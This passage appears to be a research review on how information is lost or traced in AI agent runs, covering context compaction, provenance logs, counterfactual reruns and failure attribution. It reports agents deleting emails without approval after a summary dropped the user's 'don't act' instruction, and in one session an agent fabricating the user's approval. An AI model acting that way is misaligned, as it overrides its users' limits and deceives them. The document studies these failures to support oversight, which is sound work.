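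A memory write moves the sentence out of the run. Halverson and Ackerman noticed at the hotline that people had to strip knowledge of its particular situation before storing it, then fit it to a new situation before using it. An agent that records "do not edit `tax.py`" has stripped out the mention of Friday. Consolidation might later merge this entry with one about an outside firm that supplies the shop's tax rates. If the result reads "tax code is maintained externally, do not edit", a reader can't tell that "do not edit" was one user's request for one week.

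Actions carry information out of the model. Once the model has written a tool call, fixed code handles the rest, so `price * (1 - rate)` reaches `prices.py` unchanged. Delegation depends more on what the parent agent chooses to include in its message. For example, "Fix the failing discount test" gives a sub-agent the task but omits its constraint. Fixed code could attach the user's own words to every such message, which would add a few dozen tokens.

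Rollback involves no paraphrase, but it still causes errors because it restores too little. Removing turns from the context does not undo a file write or a sent email. Shah and Kathrotia add that the server may still hold KV cache entries from the removed turns, and that these can affect later decisions even though the tokens are no longer in the request.

### What a comparison can check

When fixed code does the re-encoding, another program can usually check the result without calling a model. For a rule file, it can compare a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does) of the file on disk with a hash of the text that entered the context. After a rollback, it can check that the snapshot identifiers match. For delegation, it can confirm that the sub-agent has no permission that its parent lacked.

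Fixed code can lose information. If the discount test had rounded its output to whole numbers, it would have printed 100 instead of 99.9, as though no discount had applied. But it would have printed 100 every time, so anyone could have reproduced the loss and found the line that caused it.

Matching strings can't show whether a model's paraphrase is faithful. Suppose a summary turns the user's sentence into "avoid the tax files this week". The two versions have few words in common, and the summary isn't quite a fair rendering, since Saturday is still this week and there may be other tax files. It is worth having a program check that the name `tax.py` is still there, but the instruction's meaning may have changed even if it is.

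*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) points out that nobody can detect a summary's errors from the compacted context alone. When a pilot reads a radio frequency back to a controller, the controller can catch a mistake because the controller still has the correct frequency. After compaction, the agent has only the summary, so any check has to come from something that kept the original context.

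Shah and Kathrotia's system copies the user's constraints into a separate list before any untrusted material enters the context. After each compaction, a model judges whether every constraint on the list still holds in the summary. If one is missing, fixed code either blocks the summary or repairs it. They tested their checks on 120 runs with deliberately inserted faults, including dropped constraints, replayed approvals and incomplete rollbacks. The fixed-code checks alone caught 91.7 per cent, and the faults they missed were all constraints lost in a paraphrase that kept every identifier. Adding the model-based checks raised this to 98.3 per cent. Shah and Kathrotia built both the faults and the detector, so these rates may not carry over to agents in ordinary use. The model-based check also adds a risk, because a model that reads untrusted text can follow instructions hidden in it.

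Semenov and Dorofeev prefer deleting context to rewriting it. In their scaffold, the agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and declares which explorations each action relied on. When the context grows too long, fixed code deletes material in a set order, leaving what the user wrote intact. It deletes actions first, on the reasoning that their effects are already on disk.

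For the failing test, that order means the design would remove the record of the edit before the exploration in which the agent read `prices.py`, so the old function could remain in the context with nothing to show that it was out of date. The design also still involves some paraphrase, because when it removes the raw content of an exploration, it leaves only the description that the agent wrote when it finished exploring.

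Jiang and colleagues compare what the agent does next instead of comparing words. Their measure of a summary's distortion is

D(*m*ₜ) = E[Σ KL(π(· | *h*′ₜ, *s*) ‖ π(· | *h*ₜ, *s*))].

π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and *s* is everything that has happened since the compaction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The sum runs over every token the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the run, and E averages over the ways the run might go. By this measure, a good summary leaves the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on both this measure and task success. It scored 4.6 percentage points higher on a research benchmark and 4.3 points higher on a software benchmark than when trained on task success alone.

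This seems close to the right standard, because it measures a summary by what later steps need from it. But it treats the full-history behaviour as correct, even though models often work worse with very long inputs. It also covers only what the run happens to test, so a summary that lost the word "Friday" may score perfectly if the run ends on Wednesday.

### Content that bypasses the context window

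A scaffold can also give the model a pointer to content instead of the content itself. The pointer is a short string, such as a file path or variable name, and the model writes code that uses it to act on the content.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, an engineering post from November 2025, argues for this with an example. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools.) A user asks an agent to fetch a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a customer's record in Salesforce, a sales database. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript enters the context as the result of the first call, and the model has to write it all out again as an argument of the second. Joan does the same when she carries a number between two terminals, but the model has to copy a whole transcript. If the model writes code instead, a few lines can store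 the transcript in a variable and pass that variable to the second call.

Anthropic estimates that a two-hour meeting could add 50,000 tokens when the transcript passes through the model twice, and warns that models may make mistakes when copying long documents. The estimate looks about right, since two hours of talk at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens, which doubles to 48,000.

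The post's larger saving, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, comes instead from letting the agent read tool descriptions as it needs them rather than loading them all at the start. The stated reduction of 98.7 per cent matches these numbers, but Anthropic describes no test behind them, so they are better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Sezer (2025), in an article also called *Code Execution with MCP*, ran a test and found a smaller saving. Average input fell from 15,417 tokens to 3,310, a drop of 78.5 per cent, while average output rose from 87 to 192. Both methods succeeded every time, and code execution took slightly longer.

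Keeping content out of the context can also protect it. In another of Anthropic's examples, the software between the model and the tools replaces customers' email addresses with placeholders before the data reaches the model, then restores the real addresses before the data enters the sales database.

A model that passes on a transcript by variable name doesn't read it, so it can't notice that the transcript came from a meeting with some other customer, as it might if it had to copy the text out. Filtering also leaves data unread. Anthropic describes an agent that fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and prints five. The filter is fixed code in the sense that anyone can read it, run it again and compare the results. But a model wrote it without seeing the rows it would discard, and rerunning a badly chosen filter gives the same bad selection.

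*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies the idea to the user's entire prompt. Its scaffold, the RLM, stores the prompt as a variable in a REPL, an interactive programming session that keeps its variables from one command to the next. The top-level model, called the root, receives only the prompt's length, a short piece of its beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. The root writes code to search or divide the prompt. The REPL runs the code, and the scaffold adds a shortened version of any printed output to the root's context.

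The code can also call a language model on any piece of the prompt and save the answer in another variable. A few lines of code can make thousands of these calls in a loop, whereas an ordinary agent has to write out each sub-agent's task in full. When the code sets a variable called `Final`, the scaffold returns its value to the user, so even the answer doesn't have to fit in the root's context. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) had already proposed REPLs that open further REPLs for sub-tasks.

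Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with an agent that reads until its context is full, summarises, and carries on. The table gives the scores of both out of 100. In this comparison, the RLMs' sub-calls could not make further sub-calls.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5, summarising | GPT-5, RLM | Qwen3-Coder, summarising | Qwen3-Coder, RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA: questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
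| BrowseComp-Plus: questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG: classify nearly every entry and combine the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: the same for pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.3 | 23.1 |

For GPT-5, the RLM's median gain over summarising is 26 per cent. The RLM also cost less on CodeQA, at 11 cents a question compared with $1.31, but it cost more on the other three tasks.

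Avoiding summaries probably does not explain the most striking part of this gain, a score of 58.0 against 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. Those inputs are 32,000 tokens long and fit within GPT-5's 272,000-token context window, so the summarising agent did not need to summarise, and GPT-5 did just as badly when given the whole text. The improvement came from code that could work through the pairs systematically.

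BrowseComp-Plus is a better test, because its inputs are many times larger than the context window. But the comparison with GPT-5 is uneven because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues had the much smaller GPT-5-nano write the summaries, while the RLM made its sub-calls to GPT-5-mini. With Qwen3-Coder, for which they mention no such substitution, the RLM's lead is about 7 points, compared with about 21 with GPT-5. Switching from GPT-5 to Qwen3-Coder may itself explain some of that difference, so the size of the RLM's advantage over a good summariser remains uncertain.

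Other runs suggest that on very long inputs, much of the gain comes from the pointer. An RLM that could not make sub-calls still scored 88.0 on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, went from 0.0 to 94.0 when Zhang and colleagues put the documents in a file instead of in its prompt, which beats the RLM. On OOLONG, which requires reading and classifying almost every entry, the RLM without sub-calls scored only 36.0, below GPT-5 alone. Sub-calls can also cause problems with a less reliable model. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and the errors spread to sub-calls when those could also run code.

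An RLM therefore still relies on models to re-encode text, but each sub-call can work on a short piece, and the original stays in its variable, so anyone can check the new text against it. The root model's context is a poor guide to where the content went, because a sentence can pass from the user's prompt through a slice, a sub-call and a variable into the final answer without entering that context. An investigator therefore needs the values of the variables as well as the text of the root's calls.

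## How to establish which path the information took

A complete set of logs and saved variables shows where a piece of information could have gone. In their simulator study, Hutchins and Klausen distinguished this from where it did go. Everyone in a cockpit can hear the radio, so a first officer who sets the correct new altitude may have taken the number from the controller's voice or from the captain's readback, and the setting is consistent with both.

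Small movements can help narrow down which path the information took. At one point the first officer reaches for the altitude alerter, where the crew sets its assigned altitude, before the controller has given the new altitude. The first officer cannot have the number yet, so the expectation of one must have come some other way, probably from experience of how controllers handle a climb.

Hutchins and Klausen transcribed recordings, then described the actions, and then interpreted them. At each step, the analyst also re-encodes the information. A transcript is easier to search than a video, but it lacks whatever the transcriber left out. The description "reaches for the altitude alerter" includes a judgement about where the hand was going, and the interpretation "expects a clearance" includes a larger one. If the analyst keeps all the versions, readers can check one against another.

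Hazlehurst (2003), in *The Cockpit as Multiple Activity System*, does this with separate columns for speech, other behaviour and interpretation. As the crew of a simulated Boeing 727 prepares to take off, the second officer reads out checklist items for the first officer to confirm. At "flaps", the first officer touches a card with the take-off settings, points to the gauge that shows the flaps' position, and reports fifteen degrees for both. The first officer had set the flaps half a minute earlier and could have remembered the number, but these gestures make it much more likely that the answer came from the card and the gauge.

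The first officer then reaches for the speed brake handle and checks that it is down. The second officer asks about the speed brake nine seconds later, and the first officer answers "It's down." Someone with only the audio would think the first officer had checked when asked, but the answer probably came from memory. Hazlehurst adds that second officers often verify an item by watching the other person's hands, because they probably can't see some of the devices. Because of the early reach, the second officer had no hand movement to watch when asking. The reason for the early reach is uncertain. It may have been a practised sequence of arm movements, or the first officer may have remembered two checklist items at once.

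### What a model call can depend on

A pilot's answer can draw on anything the pilot has seen or done, and no investigator can list all of that. A model call is much more limited. The output *a*ₜ of call *t* is a fixed function of the model's weights *θ*, the full input *x*ₜ, and the random numbers *u*ₜ that the server uses to choose among likely tokens:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *u*ₜ).

Let *E*ₜ be everything that happened earlier in the run. If the random numbers do not depend on *E*ₜ once *x*ₜ is given, then

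P(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *θ*) = P(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, *θ*).

Someone who knows the model's weights and the full input to a call can't predict the output any better by learning the history too. This makes tracing attractive for agents, because earlier events can affect a call only through a medium that feeds its input, and an investigator can in principle list every such route.

The condition applies to the full input, which includes the standing instructions, tool descriptions, any images, the sampling settings and any text the provider adds out of the user's sight. It also requires the weights to stay the same, so the provider must not replace the model during a run. The server must not carry anything else over from earlier calls, a requirement that leftover cache state can violate.

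The condition also concerns probabilities, so meeting it doesn't guarantee the same output twice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model on an outside provider's servers. None of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched, while all 34 repeated calls matched on a server they controlled.

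Even when every assumption holds, the condition guarantees only that the information was somewhere in the context window, which may contain several copies of it.

### Logs and provenance labels

A useful log has to come from the scaffold's code, because a model asked where it found a number may get the answer wrong. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the scaffold write one record for every transfer. The record gives the kind of transfer, the step, the time, who or what carried it out, and with whose permission. It also lists an identifier, a hash and a provenance label for each piece of content that went in or came out. The label gives the content's source, how far to trust it and how sensitive it is. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting a record later breaks the chain.

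An investigator can start from the agent's final action and follow the identifiers backwards. Writing the records needed for this takes little time or storage. In Shah and Kathrotia's implementation, the median time to write a record ranged from about 12 to 82 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and a thousand records took up about half a megabyte.

For the failing discount test, such records would tie the line containing 99.9 to a particular run of the test command. The record of the edit would list that line along with everything else in the context. Without more evidence, the records can only narrow the source of the edit to a set of candidates.

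Summaries make the labels less precise. If a summary takes the lowest trust level among its inputs, one untrusted web page among forty messages makes the whole summary untrusted. This is safe, but the label no longer shows which sentences came from the page. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

Counts over many logs can mislead even when every log is accurate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs in which the agents met material meant to lead them into unsafe actions. In 84.9 per cent of the classifiable runs that went wrong, responses from online services had carried that material. The benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6 per cent of the classified tasks, so the count mostly reflects how they built the test, not how readily agents believe such responses. After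 adjustment for the type of task and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

### Matching content

Without good records, an investigator can look for the same content in two places. A match is stronger evidence of a shared source when it would be unlikely without one. If an agent's email contains a random six-digit order number that also appears in a file, the two almost certainly share a source, because a guess would match only about one time in a million. The 90 in the discount test is much weaker evidence, because anyone with the price and the rate can calculate it. A model may also state a fact from its training that matches a document the agent never opened.

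Matching text in two places doesn't show which way the information moved, and both copies may come from a third place. If the information was paraphrased along the way, the two texts may have no words in common even though one came from the other.

One way is to have a model read the log and judge which steps used which earlier content. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) builds a graph of these links and follows them to the source of a failure. In one example, a team of agents has to count the films that appear in both of two rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent fetches a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but puts *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead of *Demon Slayer*, so it counts five shared films instead of six. The answer appears at step 19. The method finds the mistake at step 16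 by following the chain that links steps 12, 16 and 19.

These links are interpretations. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that missing or mistaken links can spoil the result, especially in long runs.

### Changing one copy and running the agent again

Suppose the shop keeps its discounts in a file called `rates.json`, where the rate for members is 0.15. The agent reads the file on its second call, so a copy of the rate enters the context. On the sixth call it runs a program that opens the file and prints 85, the members' price for a $100 item. On the seventh it writes an email telling a customer that the price is 85.

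At the seventh call, the context contains both the rate and the printed price. The model may have copied the printed price, or it may have worked out 85 from the rate it had read earlier. The log would be the same either way.

To find out which path the information took, an investigator can restore the agent to its state just before the program runs, change the rate in one place, and let the agent continue.

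| Rate in the file | Rate in the context | Email if the model copies the printed price | Email if the model uses the rate in its context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 80 | 85 |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 85 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 80 | 80 |

The middle rows distinguish between the two paths. The last row is a check that the changes took effect, because an email that still contained 85 would mean there was a third copy.

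Changing a copy is usually a better test than deleting it. If the investigator deletes the rate from the context and the email still contains 85, the model may have used the printed price only because the rate was missing. Philosophers of causation call this problem pre-emption. Removing the actual cause makes no difference because a backup then produces the same effect.

However, a changed copy can create a conflict that the original run never contained. In the middle rows, the model reads a rate of 0.15 beside a price of 80, or a rate of 0.20 beside a price of 85. It may detect the mismatch and reopen the file, a path it didn't take in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly point out that if an agent's early mistake damaged files, a history corrected to omit the mistake no longer matches those files.

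The model's output also varies by chance, so each row needs several reruns. If the email contains 80 in 17 of 20 reruns with the changed file and 85 in the other three, the price can reach the email by either path, and the printed price was probably the source in the original run. To be sure about that run, you would also need the random numbers it used.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim about why an agent's history made it act as it did should rest on this sort of evidence. They describe several experiments that come close to providing it. Chen and colleagues moved false claims, byte for byte, between the model's own earlier thoughts and messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. After the change, models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Models therefore respond partly to a statement's apparent source, and identical text in two places can have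 quite different effects.

Another experiment, *ChainSWE*, changed the files but not the history. Coding agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when each task began from a correct version of the software, but 36.5 per cent when they inherited the files left by earlier repairs. The gap comes from the state on disk, which someone reading only the agent's messages might overlook.

### Whether the restored run is the same

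A rerun is good evidence only if nothing else has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with AgentCE-Bench, an environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. They saved 24 states partway through and restored exact copies, with matching hashes, in new processes with the same random seed as the original run. At a tool failure rate of 5 per cent, 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original, and at 20 per cent, 20 of them did.

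The cause was the way computers produce random numbers. A seed fixes a whole sequence, and each draw takes the next number in it. The original run had already used some of the sequence, but the saved states did not include the run's position in it, so the restored runs started again from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, all 24 matched. For tools, then, the independence condition held only when the recorded state included this position.

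The failure was easy to miss. Five copies restored from the same saved state always matched, so comparing them would not have revealed it. The final grade never changed either, because the program kept retrying until it succeeded. Only a comparison with the original run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating all of that run's steps, exposed the difference.

In a second environment, AppWorld, restoring the database files had no effect at first because the software kept using databases it had already loaded into memory. The discount test could fail in the same way. If the shop's program kept an old copy of the rate in memory, an investigator could change the file, see 85 again and wrongly conclude that the file did not affect the result.

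Few studies of agent failure restore a working state partway through a run and continue with the same agent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 studies of agent failure. One model found a single study that did this, and the other found three.

### Attributing an output to parts of the context

For a single model call there are no files or tools to restore, so the test is simpler. An investigator can remove one span of the input *x*, such as a sentence or a tool result, and measure how much less likely the recorded output *a* becomes. The score for span *i* is

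*s*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *x*) − log P(*a* | *x* without span *i*).

This is one form of context attribution, which traces a model's output to the parts of its input that influenced it. A high score for a span of the input means the model would have been much less likely to write the same thing without that span.

Removing one span at a time can miss information that appears in more than one place. In the discount example, the rate and the printed price might both score close to zero, because the model can write 85 from either one. The investigator would have to remove both to see the effect. With 40 spans there are about a trillion combinations, so in practice the investigator has to remove randomly chosen combinations and estimate each span's contribution from the results.

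In *Thought Anchors*, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss, Bogdan and colleagues apply a related method to the text a model writes while it reasons. They resample the reasoning to find out which steps matter. Resampling estimates the same sort of effect as rerunning an agent, but doesn't require restoring an environment.

Context attribution requires access to the model's probabilities or, without it, many repeated calls. Removing text can also leave an input unlike anything the model would normally receive, so part of the score may reflect the unusual input rather than the missing information. Because a score covers only one call, even a perfect one would show that the printed price mattered to the email, but not that the price came from `rates.json`. The investigator needs the provenance label on the printed line to establish that.

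### How well people and models find the faulty step

Most published tests ask a narrower question: given the log of a failed run, which step was responsible? Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the answer by an intervention. Let *Z* be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from correcting the action at step *t* and letting later steps adjust. The decisive error is at the earliest step where the correction would rescue the run:

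*t*\* = min {*t* : *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0}.

But the labels in their dataset, Who&When, come from three experts who read the logs of 184 failures and decided which step met the definition, not from corrected runs. This took the experts about 84 hours, and on the first pass they were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

The best of three initial methods, using GPT-4o, found the responsible step in 14.2 per cent of cases, averaged over the two halves of the dataset. One half has automatically designed teams of agents and the other has a hand-built team. Picking a step at random would average 11.6 per cent. Accuracy was higher for naming the responsible agent, at 53.5 per cent.

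Scores have since risen a lot. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0 per cent on the automatically designed teams and 29.1 per cent on the hand-built one. Deng and colleagues reached 52.7 per cent on the whole dataset with the model GLM-5.2, but only 17.2 per cent on the longest runs, of 33 to 130 steps.

Better models do not seem to be the main reason. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 the whole log and asked for the step, it scored 17.9 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from larger models with direct prompting. The links between steps matter more. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links that showed how errors had spread, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. This is fairly direct evidence that following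 information helps explain failures, even when a model has to infer the path.

The choice of dataset matters at least as much. Who&When Pro contains runs in which researchers repeated the early steps exactly and then inserted one error at a known step. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step 80.3 per cent of the time, and simply asking GLM-5.2 found it 69.7 per cent of the time. Inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot, and some answers marked wrong on the original dataset may reflect doubtful labels.

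*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets models the harder task of finding each error in a run and naming its type. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right 11 per cent of the time, with 18.3 per cent on runs where agents searched for information and 5.0 per cent on runs where they repaired software. A trace of information ought to catch failures to handle context, such as an agent ignoring an instruction it had received, but nearly every model scored zero at recognising them.

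These models dated from spring 2025, and some logs were too long for them to process. Scores for locating errors were higher, with Gemini reaching 54.6 per cent on the information searches. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines that measure as the share of a model's proposed locations that match a marked error, so a model can score well by identifying a few obvious errors and missing the rest. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a GPT-4o judge on 143 of the runs. The judge never identified the exact step, while always choosing the middle step was correct 10 per cent of the time on the information searches and 3 per cent on the software repairs.

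Shah and Kathrotia think part of the trouble is what ordinary logs leave out. They made 240 runs, 120 with inserted faults and 120 without, then tried to find the faulty step in the runs with faults using different kinds of record.

| Record available | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|
| Standard trace of model and tool activity | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
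| Transfer records without the links between pieces of content | 48.3% |
| Transfer records without approvals and cache identifiers | 65.0% |
| Transfer records without comparisons from before and after a rewrite | 83.3% |

The links between pieces of content contributed the most, as they did for Deng and colleagues. The full records also produced no false alarms on the 120 sound runs, whereas the standard trace produced them on 35 per cent.

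The 98.3 per cent is not directly comparable with the 14.2 per cent from Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults only at transfers. In the film example, the ranking table reached the second agent intact and the agent misread it, so the transfer records would contain no fault. They would still show that *Demon Slayer* was in the context when the agent made the comparison. That would rule out a lost or shortened table and place the counting error in the model call itself.

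## What is lost when an agent's context is rewritten

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, told an email agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting the inbox. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and reportedly began deleting after the size of the inbox triggered compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested experimentally whether compaction could produce this failure.

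The test inbox held 460 emails, or about 157,000 tokens, and the scaffold compacted the context when it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In the opening message, the user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The delete tool worked without approval, so this instruction was the only safeguard against deletion. Whenever the agent paused, a script sent a message to keep going, but it never authorised the agent to delete anything.

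Until compaction, every model call received the sentence word for word, and the agent deleted nothing. A model then summarized the history using OpenClaw's own compaction prompt, which has a heading for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". In one session, the summary nevertheless described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and didn't mention waiting. The scaffold in Jiang and colleagues' work would have kept the opening request beside the summary, but here the summary replaced the request along with everything else. After the next message, an instruction to continue, the agent deleted ten emails.

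Wang and colleagues produced 20 such summaries and continued each one five times, with different wordings of "continue", to make 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 30 sessions, and the summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those.

The instruction survived in five of the 20 summaries, each of which was used in five sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions that still had the instruction and in 28 of the 75 that didn't. The difference is big, but it rests on only 20 summaries. Even without the instruction, the agent deleted nothing in most sessions.

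Restoring the missing sentence provides the best evidence that it mattered. Wang and colleagues restarted all 100 sessions from the same summaries and the same mailbox, but repeated the constraint in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. Perhaps the summaries still described a deletion job, and one restored sentence could not fully correct that.

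### How often summaries keep a side constraint

The same researchers built a larger test, ConPACT, around 15 side constraints. Three limit the agent's actions, such as sending emails on the user's behalf. The others cover what information it may disclose, how it works, which answer it prefers when several would do, and what form its replies take. Wang and colleagues inserted each constraint into 50 long histories in each of three settings, usually in the first user message. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted text still contained the constraint. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries they both checked.

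| Compaction method | Kept in tool-using agent runs | Kept in research agent runs | Kept in chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Summary by Gemma-4-E4B | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Summary by Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
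| Summary by gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| Summary by GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini. The paper's headline figure, that compaction keeps 17 per cent of constraints on average, matches the plain average of these 24 numbers. It isn't the chance that any particular agent will remember an instruction, because results varied by method and setting. Keeping only the last five turns is bound to lose an opening message, and the average is 23 per cent without the two methods that write no summary. GPT-5.4-mini, given the same prompt, kept nearly everything in one setting and almost nothing in another.

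The chats are unusual because Wang and colleagues joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics to reach 100,000 tokens, so there was little to indicate to a summariser that a request in the first conversation applied to the last. But they did not make the 100,000-token research runs by joining shorter ones, and the open-weight summarisers still lost at least four in five constraints from those runs.

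Longer histories lose more when summarised, partly because the summary grows much less than the history. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 670 tokens when summarising 10,000 tokens of agent runs and about 860 when summarising 100,000. Retention in the agent runs reached about 90 per cent for the shortest histories. Retention also depended on position. With OpenClaw's prompt, the model kept 36 per cent of constraints from the start of a long agent history, 57 per cent from the middle and 80 per cent from the end, next to the instruction to summarise.

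A summary might keep a constraint's words without affecting what the agent does, so ConPACT also tests behaviour. After compaction, a model chooses between two responses to a new request, one of which breaks the constraint. The measure is effective retention:

ER = (*c*_comp − *c*_full) / (*c*_ub − *c*_full).

Here *c*_comp is the share of compliant choices after compaction, *c*_full is the share when the model has the full history but the constraint was never in it, and *c*_ub is the share when the constraint comes directly after the summary. For gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on the agent runs, the three shares are 60.7, 46.1 and 98.4 per cent, so

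ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28.

The subtraction is needed because the model made the compliant choice 46 per cent of the time by luck or habit.

Even without compaction, however, the model complied only 65.1 per cent of the time when given the full history with the constraint in place, which is an effective retention of 0.36. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore comes from the length of the history. An unaltered instruction 100,000 tokens back had a weak effect on this model. Two smaller models complied more often when given a summary than when given the full history. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, complied 59.8 per cent of the time with a summary and 45.7 per cent with the full history.

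Users can make a summariser slightly more likely to keep a constraint. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised one summariser's retention from 9 to 22 per cent. Changing the summariser's prompt to ask for every lasting constraint raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's retention in the chats from 3.3 to 37.6 per cent.

Wang and colleagues get much better results by recording constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the scaffold attaches to the summary after each compaction. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of constraints, and compliance rose to between 93 and 96 per cent. This looks like the right design, though the test probably overstates how well it works. By default the constraints opened with "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise, and the agent only had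 to choose between two answers, which is easier than managing an inbox. In the inbox test, the agent broke the restated constraint in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Rules and results over many compactions

An agent's context may be compacted a dozen times or more in a long run. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied such runs with larger models in a single scaffold, the coding agent OpenCode. One of its benchmarks, ProgramBench, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, and asks it to write a program that behaves the same way. The opening message tells the agent not to copy the original program, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation.

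After each compaction, the model's summary replaced the whole history, and another model checked which rules the summary still stated.

| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

OpenCode and OpenClaw both prompt the model to keep constraints that should persist. The reported rates of missing rules are probably a little low, because in a human check of 110 summaries, most of the judge's errors were missing rules marked as present.

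Across the models, the first summary of a run was missing 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is written from the previous one, so the agent can't recover a dropped rule from its context. But the increase also partly reflects differences between models. When the scaffold compacted at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about five compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28, so the late summaries come mostly from the models that drop the most rules.

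Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Raising it cut GPT-5.4's compactions from about 15 per run to two, but hardly changed task scores for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers, and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Its scores on ProgramBench stayed flat, and scores on a third benchmark varied too much to support a conclusion.

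They attribute this pattern to the medium in which each kind of information is stored. An agent's progress is in the code it has written to disk, which it can reread after compaction, while the rules exist only in the context. A summariser that focuses on what the agent needs to continue will keep the goal and the next steps, and a benchmark score measures little beyond progress towards that goal.

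If that is right, a saved copy of the history should help only an agent that knows it has lost something. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They report no separate figures on whether the file kept any rules from being lost, but an agent whose summary omits a rule has no obvious reason to look for it.

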